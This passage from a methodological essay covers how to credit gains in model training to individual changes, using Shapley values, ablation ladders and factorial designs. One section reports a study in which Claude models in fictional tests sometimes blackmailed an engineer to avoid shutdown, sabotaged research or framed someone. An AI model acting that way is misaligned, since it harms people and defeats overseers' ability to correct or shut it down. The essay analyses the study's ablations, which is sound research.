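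Averaging can also hide large effects of opposite sign. In the 4chan experiment, the text's effect on toxicity was +8.10 points without post-training and −11.41 with it. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, about −1.7 points or 12 percent of the gap. A reader who saw only this number might conclude that the text hardly mattered. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), which uses Shapley values to audit surveys answered by language models, gives an extreme example. Two edits to a prompt each change the result by +2 or −2, depending on whether the other edit is present, and both get a Shapley value of zero.

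Defenders of the method reply that dividing a total always requires some convention, and that equal sharing is less arbitrary than picking an order. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, built a general framework on the Shapley value for economists who study income distribution. Audoly and colleagues recommend it for economic models with many interacting parts, where an analyst would otherwise have to justify one order of removing them. Labor economists who average the two versions of a wage decomposition, and analysts who compute Shapley shares of AI progress, rely on the same reasoning. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) appeals to the intuition that two features should share the credit equally if they improve an investment portfolio only when both are present.

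The economist Roger Myerson derived the Shapley value from a different idea of fairness, that leaving out either of two players should change the other's share by the same amount. The Shapley values for the invented table meet this condition. D's share is 12 points when F is off throughout, and including F lowers it by 1.33 points. F's share is zero when D is off throughout, and including D also lowers it by 1.33 points.

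These arguments make a reasonable case for the Shapley value when a company has to divide a fixed total, such as responsibility for a failure among the teams that made the changes. They don't show that the value predicts the effect of removing a change. D's Shapley value is 10.67 points, but no removal in the table lowers the rate by that amount. Removing D from the target recipe would lower the rate by 16 points, and removing it from a recipe with only D on would lower it by 4.

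### What Shapley values add for training settings

HyperSHAP, a method by Wever and colleagues, applies Shapley values to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. Its "ablation game" matches the problem described here. The analyst takes a default configuration and a tuned one, evaluates every mixture of the two, and divides the improvement among the settings that differ. For a small transformer language model, the initial learning rate received most of the credit.

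Wever and colleagues then asked how much the model could have gained from tuning each setting, regardless of the values the tuner had chosen. On this measure, the learning rate and the optimizer's momentum were equally important and had a negative interaction, so tuning momentum instead would have produced a similar improvement. A change can therefore account for a large share of the gap in a particular recipe without being necessary.

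The HyperSHAP paper also tested whether the values were useful in practice. Tuning only the two settings that HyperSHAP ranked as most important gave better results than tuning only the top two from functional ANOVA, an older method used here to rank settings by their separate effects. This is evidence that developers should consider interactions when deciding which settings to tune, though it doesn't test whether equal sharing is the right way to count them.

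The "Shapley effects" in *Which Hyperparameters Matter?* (Aung, Shin and colleagues, 2026) have a similar name to Shapley values but divide a different quantity, the variance of a model's performance across a range of settings. Wever and colleagues show how this can differ from dividing a gap, using an example in which each of two settings adds one point to the score when it has its best value. One setting has two possible values and the other has several. If the second has ten, it accounts for a variance of 0.09, against 0.25 for the first, because a randomly chosen value is rarely the best one. Splitting the gap between the worst and best configurations would give each setting one point.

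### Reporting interactions separately

A team can list the interactions instead of dividing them among the factors. The first table in this section does this, and its seven terms reproduce all eight outcomes exactly. But the number of terms grows as fast as the number of recipes, reaching 1,023 for ten factors. The terms also depend on the starting point. The interaction between D and R is 16 points with the old fine-tuning set and 12 with the new one.

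Interaction indices summarize these terms. The Shapley interaction index of a pair averages its interaction over the possible backgrounds, in the same way that the Shapley value averages marginal contributions. In the example, it is 14 for D and R, −2 for D and F, and −6 for F and R. *Faith-Shap* (2022) introduced an index that Wever and colleagues also use, which looks for the individual and pairwise terms that best reproduce the whole table while still adding up to the gap. For the invented rates, the result is

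4.67 (D) + 2.67 (F) + 10.67 (R) + 14 (D and R) − 2 (D and F) − 6 (F and R) = 24

These six terms reproduce the rate of every mixed recipe to within 0.67 points. Splitting each pairwise term equally between its two factors gives the Shapley values, so readers who want a single number per factor can still calculate it.

The list is more useful than the shares for deciding what to do. In the list, an interaction between the new data and the new reward accounts for more than half of the gap, which suggests that undoing either one would remove most of the increase. The table of rates confirms this, since the rate falls from 34 percent to 18 percent without the data and to 16 percent without the reward. *Decompositions of inequality measures from the perspective of the Shapley–Owen value* proposes a compromise for studies of income inequality, which splits each source's share into its own part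 and a part from pairwise interactions.

### How the grouping of changes affects the shares

Suppose the team counts the new data and the new reward as one change, perhaps because the same engineers made both. There are then two factors and four recipes. The rate is 10 percent for the reference recipe, 12 percent with F alone, 40 percent with the combined change alone, and 34 percent with both. F adds 2 points to the reference recipe and subtracts 6 when the combined change is on, so its Shapley value is −2. It was −1.33 when D and R were separate, and the value differs only because the changes are grouped differently, since F and the models are the same.

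The difference comes from the three-way interaction of −4. F's share of it is a third when D, F and R are separate factors, and half when D and R are merged into one. Merging factors can change the share of an outside factor only if that factor interacts jointly with two or more of the merged factors.

This gives people an incentive to describe their work as many small changes. Suppose changes A and B improve a score by 20 points, but only together, so each gets 10. If A's developers present it as two changes, both necessary, each of the three changes gets 6.67 points, which gives A's two parts 13.33 in total and B 6.67. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* points out a related problem with summing shares. If four features of a product and 45 features of a prompt were all equally influential, the product features would get 4/49 of the total credit because there are fewer of them.

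The Owen value is one response. The analyst sorts the factors into groups and averages only over orders in which each group's members are consecutive. Each group's total is then the same as if it were a single factor, however many parts it has. The table below gives the results for every way of pairing two of the three factors.

| Grouping | D | F | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups (Shapley) | 10.67 | −1.33 | 14.67 |
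| D and R together | 11 | −2 | 15 |
| D and F together | 11 | −1 | 14 |
| F and R together | 10 | −1 | 15 |

In the example of A and B, putting A's two parts in one group restores 10 points to each side. But the Owen value still depends on which groups the analyst chooses. Groups that follow the structure of the recipe, such as all changes to the pretraining data, are easier to defend than groups formed after seeing the results. In the invented table, the choice of groups changes each share by at most one point, much less than the choice of a single order does.

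### How the scale of the outcome affects the shares

Suppose a reference recipe has an outcome of 1, adding A makes it 2, adding B makes it 3, and adding both makes it 6. The interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. However, A doubles the outcome with or without B, and B triples it with or without A. On a logarithmic scale the interaction is therefore zero:

log 6 − log 2 − log 3 + log 1 = 0

Both calculations are correct. The number of points that A adds depends on B, and the ratio by which A multiplies the outcome doesn't.

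The choice of scale can also change the shares, including their signs. The table below gives the Shapley values of D, F and R as percentages of the gap on three scales. The odds are the rate of the behavior divided by the rate of its absence.

| Scale | D | F | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 44.4% | −5.6% | 61.1% |
| Logarithm of the rate | 39.8% | +0.9% | 59.2% |
| Logarithm of the odds | 41.1% | −0.9% | 59.7% |

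On average, F slightly lowers the rate on the plain scale and slightly raises it on the logarithmic scale. F raises the reference rate from 10 to 12 percent, but lowers the rate from 40 to 34 percent when D and R are on. The decrease is larger than the increase in percentage points (6 versus 2) but smaller in relative terms (15 versus 20 percent).

Interactions measured in percentage points can mislead when rates are close to 0 or 100 percent. Suppose a model gives the desired answer 90 percent of the time, and either of two changes alone raises this to 98 percent. Together they can add at most 10 points, not 16, so the interaction must be −6 points or lower, even if the changes work in unrelated ways. If each change multiplies the odds by the same number with or without the other, the joint rate is 99.6 percent, which gives an interaction of −6.4 percentage points but none in log odds. A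 team that saw only the interaction in percentage points might conclude that the changes were redundant.

At the low end, if either change alone doubles a rate of 1 percent and both together quadruple it, the interaction is 1 point, as large as the effect of either change alone. A logarithmic scale removes this interaction but can't be used if any recipe has a rate of exactly zero, which is common for rare behaviors and short tests.

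Thresholds also create interactions. Jansma applied the method to 14 influences on the climate, and the outcome was warming above 2°C, accumulated until 2100. The first-in effects sum to 108.85 of the total 141.30 degree-years, and interactions account for the other 23 percent. An influence too weak to push warming past 2°C has no effect on this measure by itself, but it can add to the total once carbon dioxide has pushed warming past the threshold. Tests that count a response as misaligned only if its score falls below a cutoff can create interactions in the same way.

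The choice of scale should depend on the study's purpose. A company that wants to reduce the number of users who receive a bad answer should use percentage points, because that number is proportional to the rate of bad answers. A researcher who wants to know whether two changes act independently inside the model has better reason to try log odds, and should report the results on both scales if they disagree.

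### Estimating the values from few trained models

Exact Shapley values for k changes require the outcomes of all 2^k recipes. If group totals are enough, putting ten changes into four groups reduces the number of models from 1,024 to 16. The analyst can also sample the orders in which changes are added, or run a selected fraction of the recipes, though then some effects can't be told apart.

To sample, the analyst draws M orders at random, measures the recipes along each path, and averages the shares. According to Jansma, this takes at most 2 + M(k − 1) models, because all paths start and end at the same two models. The standard error of a share is its standard deviation across orders divided by the square root of M. In the invented example, D's share has a standard deviation of 6.8 points across orders. If a factor in a ten-factor recipe varied as much, a standard error of 1 point would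 take 47 orders and up to 425 models. That is less than half the training runs needed to measure every recipe, but few projects can afford 425.

Pairing each order with its reverse can do much better. When two factors interact, each gets credit for the interaction in one of the two orders, so averaging the orders splits it equally. If there are no interactions among three or more factors, a single pair gives the exact Shapley values from 2k models, or 20 for ten factors. In the example, the order D, F, R and its reverse give averages of 10, 0 and 14, each within 1.4 points of the Shapley value, and the remaining error comes entirely from the three-way interaction. Jansma notes that pairing helps when a factor's shares in opposite orders tend to fall on opposite sides of the average, but can increase the error when they don't.

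Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleIG*, choose the recipes one at a time, using the results so far. Their method has four steps:

1. Evaluate a small initial set of k + 1 combinations.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcome of every untested combination and how uncertain each prediction is. It treats combinations as similar if they differ in few factors, and learns from the data how much each factor matters.
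3. Evaluate the combination whose outcome should most reduce the uncertainty about all the Shapley values together.
4. Refit the model and repeat until the budget runs out.

Rundel and colleagues compared this adaptive method with sampling orders and several other methods on 15 problems with between 8 and 101 factors and at most 512 evaluations. Three of the problems concerned hyperparameters, with 8 or 16 settings. The adaptive method had the lowest error overall, and other methods did better only briefly and by a small margin. Testing the combination with the most uncertain prediction often did worse than choosing at random, so the gain depends on choosing combinations specifically to improve the Shapley value estimates. For up to 16 factors, the extra calculation took at most about two minutes per step, which is negligible compared with the time it takes to train a language model.

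The method should help most when a few factors interact strongly and the rest matter little, because it can concentrate on recipes that involve those few. Its advantage is less certain at typical pretraining budgets. With ten factors and a budget of 20 models, a team would have to train 11 models before it could use the method to choose the next recipe. The same budget would be enough to add the factors one at a time in one order and then in the reverse order.

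## Experiments that change one thing at a time

Few teams can afford to train a model for every combination of the changes, so most published evidence about training changes comes from experiments with roughly one model per change. Two designs are common. In a ladder, researchers add changes to the old recipe one at a time and keep each one, which gives a sequential decomposition along one path. For an ablation table, they remove one change at a time from the new recipe and restore it before removing the next, which gives leave-one-out effects.

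The ladder and the ablation both require k + 1 models for k changes, but only the ladder includes the old recipe. Unless the team also trains the old recipe, readers of an ablation table can't tell whether the listed effects sum to more or less than the gap between the old and new models. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* points out that even a clean ablation doesn't show that the components are independent.

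### A ladder from ResNet to ConvNeXt

Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, began to fall behind Transformers at image recognition around 2020. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) asked which of the Transformers' design choices could be used in a convolutional network. They changed a standard network, ResNet-50, step by step to resemble a Transformer called Swin-T, but left out attention, the mechanism that relates distant parts of the input. The original network classified 76.1 percent of ImageNet test photographs correctly. The final one, ConvNeXt-T, classified 82.0 percent correctly, compared with 81.3 percent for Swin-T.

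The largest step changed only how the network was trained. Training ResNet-50 for longer, with a newer optimizer and more heavily altered images, added 2.7 points, or 46 percent of the whole gain. Anyone who compared the original ResNet-50 directly with Swin-T would have credited those points to the architecture.

Other steps make little sense separately. Depthwise convolution, in which each filter handles only one channel of the data, lowered accuracy by 1.2 points but almost halved the computation. Liu and colleagues then used more computation to widen the layers, which added 2.2 points. Later, moving the depthwise layer earlier in each block lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, and enlarging its filters from 3×3 to 7×7 recovered 0.65. Together, these two steps left accuracy almost unchanged and cut computation by about a tenth, so a reader who looked only at the second would overrate large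 filters.

The effect of a change also depended on when it was made. Liu and colleagues report that replacing batch normalization with layer normalization (two ways of rescaling the numbers inside a network) works poorly in the original ResNet. Near the end of the sequence of changes, the same replacement added 0.06 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.09 across three random seeds.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, now produces a similar ladder for language models. Contestants try to train a small model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight H100 processors. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* divides the gains among categories of innovation and finds that architecture had the largest share. However, many records combine several changes, and Gundlach had the AI model Claude choose a single category for each record. If a record combined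 a new architecture with a new optimizer, all the credit would go to one of them.

### Removing components from a small Transformer

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used ablations to find out which inventions made language model training more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold improvement over that period. The paper measures each change by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the change reduces the training compute needed to reach a given performance. If the old version needs 100 units of compute and the new one needs 50, the gain is 2×.

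Researchers trained a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters on web text and replaced one modern component at a time with an older alternative. They tried at least three learning rates for each version. They compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

| Component | Newer version | Older version | Gain |
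|---|---|---|---|
| Position of normalization | Before each block | After each block | 1.87× |
| Optimizer | AdamW | SGD | 1.67× |
| Encoding of token positions | Rotary | Sinusoidal | 1.44× |
| Activation function | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Type of normalization | RMSNorm | LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Cosine decay | Earlier schedules | under 1.05× |

Each separate gain is below 2×. Gundlach and colleagues then built a "Retro" Transformer by reverting the activation function, the normalization (both type and position), the position encoding and the schedule at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but the measured gain was only 1.33×. For all the changes since the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, the product of the separate gains is 21.7×, while the measured gain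 was 7.9×.

The second comparison adds almost no independent evidence of interactions. The predicted 21.7× already includes the measured step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer. Dividing out the four components leaves a factor of about 6 for that step in both the prediction and the measurement, so the shortfall is the same one as before.

Gundlach and colleagues give the analogy of a modern car with the engine of a Ford Model T. It might perform much worse than the original Model T, because the old engine doesn't suit the other parts. Testing every part this way would overstate how much each one has contributed to progress since the Model T.

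The size of the shortfall depends on how it is calculated. The 1.33× figure comes from curves fitted across models of many sizes. Gundlach and colleagues note that individual training curves give 2.7×, and 5.9× for the comparison with the LSTM. The separate component gains come from models of a single size, so 2.7× seems the fairer match for the predicted 3.55×. Using it reduces the shortfall from almost two-thirds to about a quarter.

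### Redundant components or components that need each other

Gundlach and colleagues found that the effects of removing individual components, taken together, exceed the total. If the components did overlapping work, these effects would fall short of the total. The results therefore point away from overlap, although the paper calls the combined gains "sub-multiplicative", a word that might suggest it.

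The two-factor identity also holds on a log scale, where G is the log of the combined gain. The leave-one-out effects sum to G + I, and the first-in effects sum to G − I. In ordinary multiples, the interaction is the product of the removal gains divided by the combined gain, and the product of the first-in gains is the combined gain divided by the interaction.

| Measured combined gain | Product of removal gains | Implied interaction | Implied product of first-in gains |
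|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33× (fitted curves) | 3.55× | 2.67× | 0.50× |
| 2.7× (individual curves) | 3.55× | 1.31× | 2.05× |

In both rows the interaction is above 1, so the components help each other. Adding them one at a time to the Retro Transformer could therefore understate their combined value. In the first row, based on the single additions, we would expect all four components together to halve the Retro Transformer's efficiency, but they improve it. The identity is exact for two factors, and for four if only pairs interact, but interactions among three or four components could change the result.

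Four more runs, each adding one modern component to the Retro Transformer, would test this interpretation. If their gains multiply to less than the combined gain, the components do work better together. If the product is larger, the explanation must be higher-order interactions, noise or unequal tuning.

A fifth run should use the modern recipe with both the older type of normalization and its older position. Gundlach and colleagues tested the older type and the older position separately, and the published gains multiply to about 3.55× only if both are included. Part of the shortfall could therefore come from an interaction between type and position, which they count as one component. Six more recipes, each with two modern components, would complete the set of 16. The final experiments for the whole study took three days on eight GPUs, so runs of this size are practical, preferably with several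 seeds for each recipe.

To divide the total gain among the components, Gundlach and colleagues scale down the logarithms of the separate gains by a common factor, so that the gains multiply to the measured total. This reduces the gain credited to rotary encoding from 1.44× to about 1.09×. The rule is a convention, and it uses only the effects of removing each component. The effects of adding each component first could rank the components differently.

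### Adding components to an older model

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) used the opposite design, adding components one at a time to a baseline based on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They then added three of the components together. They did this with a compact model of about 50 million parameters and a full one of about 110 million.

| Added to the baseline | Gain, compact model | Gain, full model |
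|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 1.836× | 1.421× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.870× | 1.350× |
| FlashAttention | 1.063× | 1.000× |
| Product of the three | 3.65× | 1.92× |
| All three together, measured | 3.483× | 1.800× |

The measured combinations are 5 and 6 percent below the products, which is weak evidence of any interaction because noise seems to be roughly that large. FlashAttention performs the same attention calculation with fewer slow data transfers, so it should not change the number of training steps, yet the compact model shows a 6 percent gain from it.

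Sanderson and colleagues nonetheless suggest "cooperative effects" because the three components together did better than any one alone, but that would also happen if the components worked independently. The final losses of the full model support cooperation better. Adding each component alone lowered the loss by 0.044, 0.144 and 0.010, a total of 0.198, while adding all three together lowered it by 0.255. In the compact model, adding all three lowered the loss by 0.143, slightly less than the sum of the separate reductions, 0.153. The evidence for cooperation therefore depends on which outcome and model size are chosen.

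The first-in gains did not multiply to much less than the combined gain, as they should have if these components needed each other as strongly as the fitted curves suggest for the Retro Transformer. The two studies changed different sets of components, so their results don't contradict each other, but this result is a reason not to assume that modern components generally depend on one another.

### Retuning after each change

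Part of a removal effect can come from settings that nobody retuned. Gundlach and colleagues raise this problem with SGD, an older and simpler optimizer than Adam and its variant AdamW. They found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD at batch sizes above 128 (the number of text sequences the model processes before each weight update). They also acknowledge that undiscovered "golden" settings could shrink the gains they measured.

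Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, tuned Adam and SGD for a model of 160 million parameters and gave every run the same amount of text. Adam performed about equally well at batch sizes of 64, 256 and 1,024. SGD matched it at 64 but fell behind as the batches grew. At batch sizes of 8 and 16, SGD outperformed Adam in models of 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

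The leave-one-out effect of Adam can therefore be large, zero or negative, depending on the batch size. Better tuning doesn't remove this interaction. Developers use large batches to keep many processors busy, and a company that needs large batches would lose a lot by replacing Adam with SGD, even if it tuned SGD carefully.

In other cases an apparent gain comes mostly from a badly tuned baseline. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten other optimizers, several of which had been reported to be 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Tuning only the learning rate of a widely used AdamW baseline made it up to twice as fast. When Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer separately, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. Giving every optimizer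 the same settings is also unfair, because the best settings differ between optimizers. The best weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

Unequal tuning may also explain part of the shortfall for the Retro Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues tried three learning rates for most single ablations, but eight at each of 11 model sizes for the Retro Transformer. If the singly altered models had less suitable learning rates, the measured effect of each removal would be too large, and the product of those effects would exceed the combined gain even without any interaction. For ConvNeXt, Liu and colleagues instead kept one set of training settings throughout the ladder, close to those used for vision Transformers. Some steps may have helped partly because they made the network better suited to those settings.

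The result also depends on when in training researchers compare two runs. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate declines toward the end of training. Sanderson and colleagues compare the baseline at the end of its run with the altered model at the earlier step where it reaches the same loss. In their full model, rotary encoding has a smaller compute-equivalent gain than LayerNorm but a much lower final loss, so the two measures rank the components differently.

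### Gains that depend on scale and on the reference model

The experiments with SGD and Adam show that an effect can depend on batch size. Effects can also depend on the amount of training compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million, and fitted the same formula to each family:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α, which determines how fast the loss falls as compute grows, was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two Transformer curves are almost parallel, so the four components give about the same gain at every scale tested. The LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach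 4.4.

At the compute of leading models in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers gives an extrapolated gain of 352×. A better balance between model size and amount of data gives another 3.7×, and the remaining changes give 2.6×. Gundlach and colleagues put the total at about 3,360×, of which the first two changes account for 88 percent on a log scale. Their ICML 2026 abstract gave 6,930×. The total is uncertain because it extrapolates from very small models across several orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the exponents by 25 percent in either direction moves the total to 485× or 35,860×, although the same two changes remain dominant.

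In this calculation, compute is another factor that interacts with architecture. Switching to Transformers gives a 352× gain at the largest scale but only about 6× in the small experiments, which compare the LSTM with the Retro Transformer. Crediting the whole 352× to the Transformer assigns it all of the interaction with compute, but someone measuring the contribution of larger computing budgets could credit the same interaction to compute.

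This dependence on scale also makes the rate of progress depend on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, trained with more compute each year but otherwise by the same method. Their efficiency advantage grows by about 63 percent a year over LSTMs but stays at 2× over dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token. The first rate is high because the lead over LSTMs widens with more compute, and a company that already trains Transformers doesn't benefit from that.

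An ablation at one scale can't show whether a change's effect depends on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical example of a method with a compute-efficiency gain of 2× at 10^15 operations and 1,000× at 10^25. A small experiment may even give the wrong sign. In Sanderson and colleagues' compact model, sparse attention, which lets each token draw on only some of the earlier ones, had a gain of 0.515×, so it roughly doubled the compute needed. In the full model, its gain was 0.964×, close to neutral.

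### Removing steps from Claude's safety training

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used ablations to study misbehavior rather than efficiency. In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22 percent of cases across the three kinds of test. Further training on a small set of conversations, in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, reduced this to about 1 percent.

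Kutasov and colleagues produced the conversations in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act, into sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review and improve that message.
5. Generate a response, with added instructions to follow the constitution.
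6. Have Claude rewrite the response to match the relevant section more closely.

They then trained models on data made without step 4 or without step 6.

| Training data | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 4) | 22% |
| All steps except 6 | 19% |
| All steps except 4 | 2% |
| All six steps | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues write that step 6 "accounts for a 19x reduction in misalignment rate". This is correct as a leave-one-out comparison, since the rate is about 19 times as high without the step, but it isn't a share of the total improvement. Described the same way, step 4 would account for a 2x reduction, and the two steps together for a 38-fold reduction, which is more than the 22-fold reduction the whole dataset achieved. The result also doesn't show what rewriting could do without the other steps, because step 6 needs a conversation to rewrite and a section of the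 constitution to compare it with.

The 19-fold reduction is also sensitive to slight errors because its denominator is very small. Kutasov and colleagues say the difference between 1 and 2 percent is within the error bars. If the true rate with all six steps were 2 percent, the reduction would be 9.5-fold. The change in percentage points is more stable. Omitting step 6 raises the rate by about 18 points, compared with a total improvement of 21 points. This is strong evidence that a team using this pipeline should keep the rewriting step.

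The value of rewriting may depend on the rest of the data. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on scenarios that closely resembled the tests. Training on responses that merely avoided the misconduct lowered its rate from 22 to 15 percent. When they generated the responses with added instructions about ethics, much as in step 5, the rate fell to about 3 percent without rewriting. In the advice dataset, responses at the same stage, before rewriting, left the rate at 19 percent. The dataset of test-like scenarios was about ten times as large, so the comparison doesn't show whether the difference came from the kind of scenario or the amount of data.

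### The missing combination

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether several kinds of safety training work together. They trained some models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, written like ordinary pretraining text, and then fine-tuned each model on chat data. This gave them four snapshots of a smaller model.

| | Generic chat data | High-quality data on avoiding harm | High-quality data on Claude's values |
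|---|---|---|---|
| Without constitutional documents | Snapshot 1 | Missing | Missing |
| With constitutional documents | Snapshot 2 | Snapshot 3 | Snapshot 4 |

Each snapshot then went through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Comparing snapshots 1 and 2 gives the effect of the documents when the chat data are generic. Comparing snapshot 2 with 3 or 4 gives the effect of high-quality chat data when the model has seen the documents. No snapshot combines high-quality chat data with no documents, so these comparisons can't show what that chat data would do alone, or whether the documents would still help a model trained on it.

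Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the improvements from documents, chat data and reinforcement learning "stack on top of each other". The snapshots support the claim that better chat data improved a model that already had the documents, but not the claim that the separate effects add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rate of misbehavior falls from 40 percent in snapshot 1 to 30 percent in snapshot 2 and 20 percent in snapshot 3. The missing model is the one with the better chat data but without the documents. If its rate were 30 percent, the two effects would be additive. At 20 percent, the documents would be unnecessary once the chat data were good. At 40 percent, the chat data would work only with the documents. The existing snapshots would show the same steady improvement in all three cases.

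The claim that the documents and better chat data interact "positively with RL" is partly testable. Every snapshot was tested before and after reinforcement learning, so comparing snapshots 1 and 2 shows whether the benefit of the documents grew, at least with generic chat data. For the interaction to be positive in percentage points, snapshot 2's lead must widen. The shorter version of the study, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, reports a weaker result, that the more aligned snapshots "maintained that lead" during the run. A constant lead in percentage points means no interaction on that scale, but if both rates fall, the interaction is still positive in relative terms.

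The same comparison is possible for the better chat data only among models that have already been trained on the documents. Two more snapshots, each trained on one kind of high-quality chat data but not on the documents, would complete the table. Giving both the same reinforcement learning would show whether each method helps without the other, and whether their combined effect changes during that last stage.

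## Factorial experiments on training recipes

In a factorial experiment, researchers train models on a balanced set of recipes, with each change on in half of them and off in the other half. A full factorial design includes all 2^k recipes for k changes. It would fill the empty cells in the table of Claude snapshots, and it provides every outcome needed for Shapley values or any other split. A fractional design includes a selected part of the recipes, often a half or a quarter, which saves training runs but makes some effects impossible to separate from each other.

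### Why each run serves every comparison

In the invented example with new pretraining data (D), a new fine-tuning set (F) and a new reward (R), four of the eight recipes include D and four don't. The same eight models also divide four against four by F, and again by R, so each model contributes to all three main effects. With N runs in total, a main effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 runs. If each run has an independent error with variance σ², each average has a variance of 2σ²/N, and the main effect has a variance of

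2σ²/N + 2σ²/N = 4σ²/N

The difference between two single runs has a variance of 2σ². A main effect estimated from 16 runs has a variance of σ²/4, one eighth as large. To test five changes one at a time with the same precision, a team could train eight models on the old recipe and eight with each change, or 48 in all.

Medical researchers use factorial designs for the same reason. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes IMPROVE-2, a trial of seven components of a treatment for depression. Its planners calculated that 632 participants would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a small effect of any component. Testing each component in a separate two-group trial with the same power would take about 632 people per trial, or more than 4,400 in total.

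As in the ISIS-2 trial, the extra precision carries over to one particular recipe only if the factors don't interact.

### Half the recipes and aliasing

Suppose the chatbot team can train only four of the eight recipes. It could train the three recipes with a single change and the one with all three changes, or the other four. Both halves are balanced, but they give very different main effects.

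| Recipes trained | D | F | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 11 | −1 | 15 |
| D; F; R; D, F and R | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| None; D and F; D and R; F and R | 14 | −8 | 16 |

With the four recipes in the second row, the new fine-tuning set (F) seems to raise the rate of the unwanted behavior by 6 points, although it lowers the rate by 1 point on average across all eight recipes. In those four, F is on exactly when D and R are both on or both off, so the same calculation gives both F's main effect and the two-way effect of D and R. The two-way effect is 7 points, and the result is the sum of the two effects, −1 + 7 = 6. With the other four recipes, the result is the difference, −1 − 7 = −8. Statisticians call the two effects aliases of each other. Training more seeds of the same four recipes would give a more precise estimate of the sum but wouldn't separate its parts.

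*The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I* (Box and Hunter, 1961) explains how to choose the recipes so that aliasing does less harm. Experimenters usually select a half using the interaction among all k factors, as in the example above. With three factors, each main effect is then aliased with a two-way effect. With five factors and 16 runs, each main effect is aliased with a four-way effect, and each two-way effect with a three-way effect. This is a "resolution V" design, in which no main or two-way effect is aliased with another main or two-way effect.

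Such a design works well if interactions among three or more factors are negligible. Box and Hunter expect this when outcomes vary smoothly or when the versions of a factor are broadly similar. A trial of five components of HIV care used the same kind of half fraction. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum* justifies this choice on the grounds that the trial's theoretical model predicts no sizeable three-way or four-way interactions. Developers of language models rarely have a theory that could justify such an assumption.

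Researchers can instead run the experiment in stages. In one of Box and Hunter's examples with four factors, the first eight runs give only the sum of two aliased effects, the interaction between factors 1 and 2 and the interaction between factors 3 and 4. That sum is −1.6. The remaining eight runs give the first interaction minus the second, which is 0.8, so the interactions are −0.4 and −1.2. A researcher who stopped after eight runs and attributed the whole −1.6 to factors 1 and 2 would have missed that most of it came from factors 3 and 4.

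A much smaller fraction can be enough when only a few changes matter. According to Box and Hunter, 32 runs can cover up to 16 factors and still include every combination of any three of them. This would suit a team that has ten changes and expects most of them to do nothing, which is roughly what Fawcett and Hoos found with their tuned solvers. It works less well if many changes have moderate effects, because the two-way effects are aliases of one another.

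### Five changes to a small Transformer

Sengupta used the 16-run design to test five changes to a small language model:

- A gate on the output of each attention layer, with narrower feed-forward layers so that the model has about the same number of active parameters.
- Muon, a newer optimizer, in place of AdamW for most of the weights.
- Extra normalization of the token embeddings and of each layer's output.
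- Mixture-of-experts layers in seven of the eight blocks.
- A hybrid design that replaces six of the eight attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, which store earlier text in a memory of fixed size.

The 16 recipes are those with an odd number of changes. Five have one change, ten have three, and one has all five. Each model had about 51.5 million active parameters and trained on 300 million tokens of web text. Sengupta trained every recipe with two seeds, for 32 runs, and measured the loss on held-out text in nats per token. A reduction of 0.01 nats means the model assigns about 1 percent more probability to the correct next token, averaged geometrically.

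| Change | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Mean effect on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layers | −0.0964 | −0.1001 | −0.0983 |
| Muon | −0.0486 | −0.0526 | −0.0506 |
| Hybrid | −0.0369 | −0.0361 | −0.0365 |
| Extra normalization | −0.0190 | −0.0198 | −0.0194 |
| Gate | +0.0021 | +0.0015 | +0.0018 |

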